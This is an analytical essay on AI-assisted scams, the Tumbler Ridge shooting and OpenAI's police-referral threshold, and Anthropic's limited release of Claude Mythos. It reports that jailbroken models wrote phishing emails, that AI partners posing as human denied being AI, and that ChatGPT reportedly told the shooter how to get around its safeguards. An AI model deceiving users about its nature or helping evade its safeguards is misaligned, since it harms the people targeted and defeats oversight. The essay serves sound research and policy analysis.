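A request to translate an affectionate message into Spanish could come from a scammer or from someone whose partner speaks Spanish. Gressel and colleagues tested whether filters could recognise a scam from a whole conversation. They had a model write 250 week-long chats covering the first contact and trust-building stages of a romance-baiting scam, which leads from affection to a fake investment. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the chats for realism. The researchers ran every message through three filters available to developers, Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. None of the filters detected the scam in any chat. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the chats, but always for the wrong reason, such as classifying friendly teasing about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

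Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of tax scams and 75.6% of e-commerce scams in the same test, because those contain threats or obvious tricks with money. OpenAI and Google had designed their filters mainly for abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. The result is also weak evidence about the tools OpenAI's own investigators use, which can examine a whole account. But the test shows that the longest part of a romance scam contains almost nothing for a harmful-content filter to detect.

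Investigators therefore have to combine weak signs. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts that translate affectionate messages belongs to a scammer, and three independent signs are each 50 times as common among scammers as among other users. The signs might be writing to dozens of people under one invented name, sharing a payment card with similar accounts, and using a phone number that WhatsApp has banned. One sign raises the probability that an account is a scammer's to 0.5%, two raise it to 20%, and all three raise it to 93%. Real signs often overlap, which would make the last figure too high. OpenAI would also need WhatsApp's help to learn that a phone number had been banned.

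A scam group's office work can reveal it more clearly than its messages do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to write daily reports. These listed a "kill" value for each target, the amount the scammers hoped to take at the end. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Few honest users would produce such records, but a more careful group could keep them elsewhere.

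Different companies also see different parts of the same fraud. OpenAI can read what an operator types but usually can't see whether the target paid. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages, but it knows which accounts contact many strangers and which ones people report. A bank sees the transfer. Sharing these signals helps each company find accounts it would otherwise miss, but an innocent person can also lose several accounts because of one false suspicion. The companies have published too little about the signals they exchange for outsiders to judge how often that happens.

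### What recurs in the companies' reports

Translation and Cambodia recur in OpenAI's scam reports. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), from February, describes a group that used ChatGPT mostly to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. The group looked for men over 40, often in medical professions, and replied to their posts about golf. Many attempts failed because the target recognised the scam or told the operator to go away. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes another group, which translated between Urdu and English. In a task scam, the victim takes a well-paid online job and then has to pay to collect the earnings, which don't exist. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), from June, covers a group that offered such jobs in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole.

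OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) concluded that most groups were fitting AI into their existing methods. One group invited targets to WhatsApp chats in which half a dozen accounts discussed investments. The scammers had written all the accounts' messages and translated them from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

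OpenAI's February 2026 report gave the name "Date Bait" to the network with the "kill" values, which ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Social media advertisements sent them to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators and automated software then continued the conversation on Telegram. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day.

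The other network, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, offered to recover the money, and charged fees in advance. OpenAI notes that the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings, so the evidence in this case goes beyond the scammers' own messages.

The Poipet report adds more detail about the range of scams and forced labour than about new uses of the model. It describes nothing as automated as Date Bait. OpenAI's reports therefore don't show a steady move towards automation, though OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

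Anthropic's cases include more people who build tools for other criminals. A threat report by Anthropic (2025) describes a Telegram bot for romance scammers that had over 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Anthropic learned of it from an independent researcher. In the same report, the operator of a shop for stolen credit cards used Claude to write software that switched between three card-checking services and slowed its requests to avoid detection. Another person used Claude to set up a service selling synthetic identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) also describes a network of fake dating apps.

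OpenAI and Anthropic describe the model's contribution differently. OpenAI calls AI a "scaling and efficiency tool" and thinks a scam's success depends heavily on how scammers reach their targets, for example through well-aimed advertisements. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that AI could "dramatically lower barriers" to deception because people could write convincingly in a language they barely knew. The difference comes partly from the cases involved. Scam workers could already get chats translated, and the model makes this faster, but it also lets people who cannot program build criminal businesses they could not have built without it.

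In its 2026 report, Anthropic calls this contribution "uplift", meaning how much more harm people cause with AI than without it. It considers speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but a company that reads only the scammers' requests has no record of what they would have achieved without the model. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so they don't show what ordinary fraud with Claude looks like.

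### What the experiments found

Experiments can make the comparison that the threat reports can't. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared several kinds of phishing email, which tries to get the recipient to open a harmful link or give away information. The share of people who clicked was:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
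|---|---|
| Control group | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI system alone | 54% |
| AI system with human corrections | 56% |

The AI system persuaded as many people as the experts did without needing an expert for each message, which is a large advantage for a group that sends thousands. The system also used public information about recipients, so its lead over the control emails may come from that research as much as from its writing.

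*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test of AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, run with Reuters journalists. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study on emails. Each received one to three messages, and anyone who clicked on the link landed on a page that explained the test. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails sent.

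Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta's models, three from Grok and one from Claude. None of the 33 written by GPT succeeded, but this doesn't prove that GPT writes worse phishing emails. If its emails had worked as well as the average, there would still have been about a 22% chance of no clicks. The study had no emails written by people for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by people. Clicking is also several steps away from losing money. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

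Heiding and Lermen also tested whether six leading models would write such messages. They used ten prompts in each of four styles, from open requests for phishing to claims that the safety filters were off. Claude and GPT-5 were the most likely to refuse, but a scammer could use one of the other four. Each of those complied with at least 70% of the prompts in at least one style, according to a model that graded the replies.

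Romance scams take longer, and Gressel and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on them. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed to be human. One was a person with six hours of training. The other was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and designed to make typing errors, delay its replies and restart conversations that had gone quiet. Both followed a trust-building plan that the researchers based on scammers' manuals. Participants had to message each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and on the last day both partners asked them to install a harmless app.

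Participants rated the AI partner as more trustworthy than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if they trusted both equally). They also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When it made a request involving the app, 46% complied, compared with 18% for the human partner. One participant asked the AI partner directly whether it was using AI and believed its excuse. The researchers later asked similar questions of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were instructed to pose as human, and none ever admitted to being an AI.

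The numbers are small: 46% and 18% of 22 people are about ten and four. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some participants may simply have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners had other work experience but little practice in deceiving people, unlike someone who has spent months in a compound. It is also much easier to agree to install an app than to send one's savings. The result is good evidence that a model could handle the weeks of friendly conversation in a romance scam, but weak evidence that it would outperform professional scammers.

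All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models can hold longer and more coherent conversations, so they are probably better at deception, though some may refuse more often.

Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam compound insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. In one division with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, the stages a model could most easily take over. Senior staff handled the final stage. Insiders said that compounds had not automated more because trafficked workers still cost less than using a model through an API. If models become cheaper than workers, compounds may imprison fewer people but reach many more victims.

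### How much money people lose

C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a study by a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, cites a rise in reported fraud losses in the United States from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. Most victims never report a loss. The Federal Trade Commission estimates that losses in 2024 were nearly $200 billion, about 16 times the reported amount, according to the Associated Press (AP). That year, just over 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing almost $4.9 billion to online fraud, an average of about $33,000 each.

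These figures don't isolate the effect of language models. They cover many kinds of fraud, and the rise is measured from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's launch. People may also have become more willing to report fraud.

ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an AP story, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil from India to a compound in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He often chatted with more than 100 people in one shift, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. Most of them probably never paid, though the story calls them all victims.

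C4ADS examined software of this kind, including KT Smart Translation, which connects to 14 messaging and social media services and covers more than 100 languages. It also has a role-play chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps users pose as members of a profession they know nothing about. For translation, the program offers ChatGPT alongside Google Translate, DeepL and the Korean service Papago, so a scammer without ChatGPT could still have reached people in many countries. ChatGPT probably helps scammers more with keeping up a character and answering unexpected questions.

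Blockchain analysts working for AP found that scammers who bought KT or a second suite of programs took in tens of millions of dollars. This total is more closely tied to AI-based tools than the national statistics are, but it includes money the same people would have stolen with older software.

### Does ChatGPT prevent more scams than it supports?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers used it for scams. It said that people checked suspicious messages with ChatGPT millions of times a month, and that in every operation it described, the model had helped someone recognise the scam. This benefit is plausible, because a worried person can paste in a message at any hour and get a sensible answer within seconds.

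The ratio is much less informative than it sounds. OpenAI did not explain how it counted either kind of use, and "up to" means that three is the highest figure. Scammers' requests are also harder to recognise, because scammers hide their purpose while people checking a message usually state theirs. If OpenAI recognised every check but only a third of scammers' requests, a counted ratio of three to one would really be one to one. Even taken at face value, a ratio of no more than three with two million checks a month would mean at least about 670,000 uses by scammers each month.

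Even an accurate ratio would compare unequal things, because one person's check protects at most that person and a few relatives, while a scammer can send one generated advertisement to thousands. Many people who check a message already suspect it and would not have paid anyway. Romance scam victims are the least likely to check, because they trust the sender and scammers often tell them to keep the relationship secret. OpenAI could make a better case by following up with a sample of users who checked a message to see whether ChatGPT was right and whether its answer changed what they did.

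### What happens after a ban

A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), a blog post about the Poipet case, asks how long the network used ChatGPT, how much OpenAI earned from it, and why OpenAI needed WhatsApp to find it.

OpenAI hasn't published how many accounts there were or how long they were active, so outsiders can't answer the first question. A ban prevents most of the harm an account could do if it comes after two days, but little if it comes after a year. The company could publish the typical time between an account's first fraudulent request and its ban without revealing how it detects scammers.

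OpenAI's income from the scammers was probably trivial. If 200 accounts had each paid $20 a month for half a year, OpenAI would have received $24,000. The cost of looking for fraud is a stronger financial reason for a company to neglect it.

The scam messages looked harmless, but OpenAI also had more suspicious conversations on its own computers, about workers' fines, detention and escape attempts. A classifier trained to find signs of forced labour might have led investigators to the same accounts earlier. It would also flag charity workers, journalists and trafficked people asking for help, so someone would have to read the conversations before banning anyone.

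OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to restart after being banned, and change some of their habits to avoid detection. One group told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp removed another group's fake investment chats, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. After the Poipet bans, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the network to return, but it has not said whether they worked.

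Scammers who lose access to one model can also switch to another. C4ADS found that CloudSeven, an employee-monitoring program in the second software suite, could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. C4ADS could not tell which ones customers used.

Scammers would lose little quality by moving to open-weight models, since most of their requests are for translation and short messages. Anthropic found no fraud on its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, in the cases it published in September 2026, which suggests that scammers do well enough with weaker ones. According to Gressel and colleagues, compound managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear makes sense for a chatbot running on a Chinese company's computers, but not for a downloaded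 copy. Scammers may have stayed with ChatGPT because it is convenient and new accounts are easy to get. If bans became more effective, some would probably switch, and OpenAI could no longer see their activity.

Acting against suppliers may achieve more than banning individual workers, because one supplier can serve many compounds. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings about the software. The company behind CloudSeven closed in December 2025, blaming hackers, around the time a large Telegram marketplace for scammers stopped trading. But C4ADS found that some of the company's web pages then sent visitors to a similar product, whose own website the Chinese authorities had seized.

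C4ADS proposes that AI companies check customers' identities before giving them access to an API. This would deter some suppliers, but compounds already buy other people's identity documents to set up social media profiles, for $70 to $100 each, according to the insiders. A check would work better if the company also asked what the customer's product does and compared the answer with the customer's traffic.

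These measures cost money, and the communications scholar Sascha Meinrath told AP that for American companies "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero". Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have introduced rules that require companies to do more against scams or face penalties, while the United States relies on voluntary cooperation. Heiding and Lermen want AI companies to be legally required to monitor for such misuse, and perhaps to pay for losses caused by inadequate safeguards.

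Liability would give companies a reason to spend more, and it would suit victims who never accepted OpenAI's terms. But a victim would first have to find out which model, if any, was used to help write the messages. Only the scammers and the AI company would know that, so the duty to monitor would probably have to come with a duty to keep records and disclose them to a court.

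## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: when to report a user to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. Like most fraud victims, the people she killed had no part in the conversations, but here OpenAI's staff had read some of them long before the shooting.

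Accounts of the attack disagree on some basic facts. Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a commentary for a Minnesota law journal, dates it to 12 February. But *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a statement published on 11 February by the RCMP, Canada's national police force, dates it to 10 February. The often repeated figure of about 25 wounded comes from an early count of people with possible injuries. An air ambulance took two seriously injured survivors to hospital, but medical staff found no discernible physical injuries in those who went to the local clinic.

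### From the first flag to the attack

In June 2025 Van Rootselaar, then 17, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. People who later sued the company allege that two of the reviewers considered her a credible threat (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

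She then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, admitted this in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February and promised better detection of such users (O'Leary, 2026). The ban therefore did little to stop her from using ChatGPT, and OpenAI lost track of someone it already suspected. A company that bans a user as too dangerous to serve, but not dangerous enough to report, may end up knowing less about that user than before.

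Warning signs had also appeared outside OpenAI, but nobody had all of them. The shooter had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. The police had visited her home over mental health problems as recently as spring 2025. They had also once seized guns there, then returned them to their lawful owner.

### What "imminent and credible" means

The referral threshold is the level of danger at which a deployer reports a user to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that staff had not found planning that met this standard.

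A threat is "credible" if the user means it and could carry it out, and "imminent" if the attack would happen soon. An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. In an American criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, investigators say he discussed preparing the shooting with Van Rootselaar between November 2025 and the day of the attack. OpenAI may therefore have applied its rule correctly in June. But the rule was poorly suited to this kind of crime, because an attack that takes months to prepare is not imminent for most of that time, when the police have the best chance of preventing it.

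OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary explained in her letter that a user can pose a risk without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of planned violence, so staff no longer need all three before they refer a case. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

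The wording of the threshold has hardly changed. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI still promises to notify the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But its staff may now infer more from incomplete evidence. This flexibility is sensible, since people rarely announce a crime in full, but it means outsiders can't tell from the published rule which conversations OpenAI will report.

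O'Leary dates the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI had probably changed at least some of its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon later asked for a similar review, in which the company would reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP. Such a review takes much less work than searching all conversations again, because it covers only people who have already attracted suspicion.

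### The arithmetic of false alarms

A lower threshold would have caught Van Rootselaar, but it would also have caught many people who were no danger to anyone. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning violence, and that a classifier flags 99% of them and only 0.1% of everyone else. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would receive reports on 99 people who are planning violence and about 100,000 who are not, so only about one report in 1,000 would be correct.

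The classifier in this example is very accurate, but nearly all its flags are wrong because only one in a million users is planning violence. Even perfect detection would add only one more true flag. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate about a thousandfold, to one in a million.

A real system may do worse, because it evaluates messages as well as people. If it had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each message, and the errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The risk would be higher for a crime novelist than for someone who asks for recipes.

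Human review changes the result a great deal. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, and investigators then refer 80% of the remaining true cases and 2% of the false ones:

| Stage | People planning violence | Other people | Share planning violence |
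|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Referred to the police | 71 | 20 | 78% |

Most referrals would now be justified, but the company would have missed 29 of the 100 people planning violence, including 28 whom its classifier had flagged. If any of those 28 carried out an attack, the case would look like Van Rootselaar's, in which employees reviewed the user but didn't refer her to the police. Such a case therefore doesn't prove that the threshold was too high, since any threshold strict enough to protect most innocent users will lead to some cases like it.

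Lowering the threshold would add far more false reports than true ones. If the reviewers passed on 98% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, and the company reported all of them, the police would receive 97 true reports and 10,000 false ones. The company would report eight more people planning violence than under the stricter review, but also 9,000 more innocent people, or about 1,100 mistaken reports for each additional true one.

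At ten minutes per flag, reading 100,000 flags takes about 16,700 hours, roughly a year's work for eight people. A company of OpenAI's size can afford several times that. The more serious drawback is the harm to users whom it reports by mistake.

Evidence from outside the company can also help. Suppose the police receive the 1,089 cases that passed the stricter review, 8% of which are true, and check their own records for a recent crisis call to a home with guns. If such a record is 20 times as common among people planning violence as among the others, 64% of the cases with a record are true. This is the best argument for referring a case before the company is sure, because neither side could become that confident alone. But the police would still learn the names of about 1,000 innocent people and read what they had written in private.

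### Preventable deaths and mistaken reports

British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible, because a report about violent fantasies might have led the police to visit her again or to hesitate before returning the guns, which they reportedly gave back only weeks before the shooting. But the police already knew that she had serious mental health problems, and a report in June would have reached them months before the alleged preparations began. The call would have improved the chances of preventing the attack, but it is unknown by how much.

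A user has no strong claim to secrecy about a plan to kill people, as those who favour more reporting also point out, but the company has to read and pass on the conversations of many people who have no such plan. Someone may describe a shooting because they survived one, are writing a screenplay, or have intrusive thoughts that horrify them. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but its published account doesn't describe any way to contest a report to the police, and users who never learn of a report can't object to it.

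A mistaken report can also be dangerous. OpenAI raised this concern after the shooting, and Van Dort agrees that officers' arrival may startle someone and escalate into serious harm. The risk depends on what the police do with a report. They might endanger a frightened person by sending armed officers to their home at night, but not by checking a database.

Nobody has published the numbers needed to compare the two dangers. Suppose that one in ten of the eight additional people in the example would have attacked, that the police would have stopped half of those attacks, and that each would have killed eight people. The lower threshold would then save about three lives on average. If one in 1,000 of the 9,000 mistaken reports led to a serious injury, nine people would be hurt. Slightly different assumptions would change which danger seems greater, so the case for a lower threshold depends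 heavily on how carefully the police handle reports.

The third objection is that people may stop seeking help. A man who fears that he might hurt his brother may be less willing to tell ChatGPT if he thinks the police will read it, and he may have told nobody else. But it is unclear how much help he would lose, because although OpenAI trains ChatGPT to de-escalate and suggest professional support, chatbots often encouraged violent thoughts in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. He may be better off not confiding in a chatbot that would have agreed with him.

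People with real plans can avoid detection too. Someone who knows that OpenAI reports threats made in ChatGPT can run an open-weight model on their own computer instead. Many won't bother, just as the scammers kept using ChatGPT for their office work. But reporting probably works better on impulsive or confused people than on careful ones.

A company also has options between staying silent and calling the police. Van Rootselaar was still a minor in June 2025, so in principle OpenAI could have tried to reach a parent, though it did not yet offer parental alerts. A crisis team without police officers might suit many uncertain cases better. A mistake does less harm with these options, so a company could reasonably use them at a lower level of suspicion than it requires for calling the police.

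### Therapists and social networks

The best-known duty to warn comes from California. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten. The case also shows that reporting a threat to the police may not be enough to prevent violence.

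Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argues in his suit that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. OpenAI also argues that a therapist's duty concerns serious threats against "a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

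The point about licences is correct but does not explain why an unlicensed listener with the same knowledge should be free to stay silent. The second point is stronger. O'Leary's letter implies that the June conversations lacked a clear target, means or time, and a therapist might not have had a duty to warn anyone on that evidence either. Therapists also know their patients, can ask them questions and see perhaps a few dozen people a week, so they face far fewer false alarms than in the calculation above. But a case that has reached a dozen employees is no longer one flag among 100,000. A narrow duty that began only when trained reviewers had concluded that a threat was credible would avoid most of the false alarms.

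American law mostly allows social networks and other online services to report users but doesn't require it. Van Dort explains that the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers from giving customers' messages to the government, makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Canadian law has a similar exception. In her view, OpenAI therefore broke no reporting law in either country. It probably could have lawfully reported Van Rootselaar too, though it might have worried that a vague threat didn't count as an emergency.

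US law does require providers to report any child sexual exploitation material they know of to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house that forwards reports to the police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. But the law does not require providers to look for the material. Van Dort proposes a similar system for violent threats. Companies would send a tipline the content that their algorithms flag as seriously threatening, and independent experts would decide whether to involve the police.

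Independent experts would be less worried about a company's reputation, and they could compare reports from several companies, such as OpenAI and Roblox. But the analogy is imperfect because an abusive image is illegal in itself and a program can match it against known images, whereas a description of a shooting may be fiction. If the tipline received every automatic flag, the company in the example would send it the conversations of about 100,000 innocent people. The proposal would work better if the company's reviewers first removed the obvious mistakes.

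The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to promptly inform the authorities when they find content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's because a suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as content that a platform hosts for its users.

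### The lawsuits

Families of the victims began suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in April 2026, and thirty more plaintiffs followed in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving a mediation process, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). It also alleges, much as the American states do, that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe. By November the court had 41 suits.

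OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, and many witnesses live there. The plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. The plaintiffs also have a financial reason to prefer California, because British Columbia's law on wrongful deaths might allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs. Both sides have a point. The disputed decision was made in California, but whether a report would have prevented anything depends on what the Canadian police would have done with it.

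In November and again on 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits on the grounds that it had no duty to warn the police. It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot just as it protects books and video games. That argument applies at most to what ChatGPT wrote, so it offers little defence against the claim that managers should have called the police.

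The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding the attack, so ChatGPT's replies matter to the case. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises reports by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards and called an ammunition device she had made "super cute". OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. OpenAI also says that she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT, said she would use another company's model, and then cut her use by over 90%.

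These numbers suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they don't excuse any harmful replies that got through. They also weaken OpenAI's position on the duty to warn, because ChatGPT surely refuses few users 1,800 times, and a program could have counted the refusals even if no employee read them.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations entirely secret. She ordered the release on 8 December of court papers that quote them, with guidance on making weapons and the names of some third parties removed. The parties to the case still have to negotiate over the complete logs. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI had even fewer legal obstacles to calling the police than Van Dort assumed.

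OpenAI has made a similar argument about the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman has sued it in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI would find it much harder to claim ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, because its employees had read the conversations and debated them.

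A court that relied on this difference could discourage companies from looking for threats. If a duty to warn arises only once employees have read a threat, a company can avoid it by employing fewer reviewers. If a company were instead liable for every threat in its records, it would be pushed to report almost anything. A better rule would require reasonable monitoring and judge the company by whether it followed a sound procedure, not by whether a particular user later became violent.

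Altman apologised publicly in a letter to the community, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The apology implies that reporting the user would have been right, but not that the law required it.

### Canada's proposals and the missing figures

Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its procedures. OpenAI's letter with the looser criteria came two days after that meeting and also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police.

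In June the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which sets safety requirements for AI chatbots as well as social media and creates a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). CFJC Today's *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbot companies would have a duty to act responsibly and would need protocols for intervening in crises such as those involving self-harm or suicide. Such protocols can range from displaying a helpline number to alerting the authorities, so their effect depends on the detailed requirements.

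In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). If the change included a penalty for failing to report a threat, it would need to define "threat" narrowly. Otherwise, missing one attacker would harm a company far more than making a thousand mistaken reports, so the company would lower its threshold for reporting users.

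In its letter, OpenAI also promised work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The company's page *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline from January to June 2026, but gives no number of users whom OpenAI referred to the police over possible violence. It also lists 28 emergency requests for user data in those six months, up from ten in the previous six, when OpenAI disclosed data in one case. But governments made these requests, so they don't show how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need the number of referrals, the share that the police considered groundless, and what happened to the people concerned.

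## Claude Mythos and the return of limited release in 2026

Anthropic checks users of its Claude Mythos models before they can send a first message, whereas OpenAI's staff looked into the Tumbler Ridge shooter only after a program had flagged her conversations. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and did not offer it for public sale because of its skill at hacking. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Fortune (2026) cited a report that Anthropic had privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

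According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the first recipients were eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They received the model for defensive security work. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in credits. It wanted defenders to have the model before attackers had similar ones.

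On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### Why the same skill serves attackers and defenders

A software vulnerability is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers did not intend. For example, a program might reserve space for a name of 100 characters but never check the length. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, and a carefully constructed one can make the computer run the sender's commands. A model finds the mistake by reading the code, noticing the missing check and entering a long name to see whether the program crashes. It proves that the mistake is serious by writing an exploit,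 which is a working attack. The same steps help defenders, who add the missing check, and attackers, who use the exploit.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. The model also wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing fake bank website. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

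After finding a flaw, defenders have more left to do than attackers. They must write a fix, test it and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without it. Publishing a fix also helps attackers locate the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Someone who installs updates once a month could therefore be exposed for weeks.

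A classifier can't determine from the text of a request like "write an exploit for this flaw" whether it came from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic can block such requests from everyone, which also hinders defenders, or find out who is making them. It now does both, using two versions of the same model.

### The version anyone can buy

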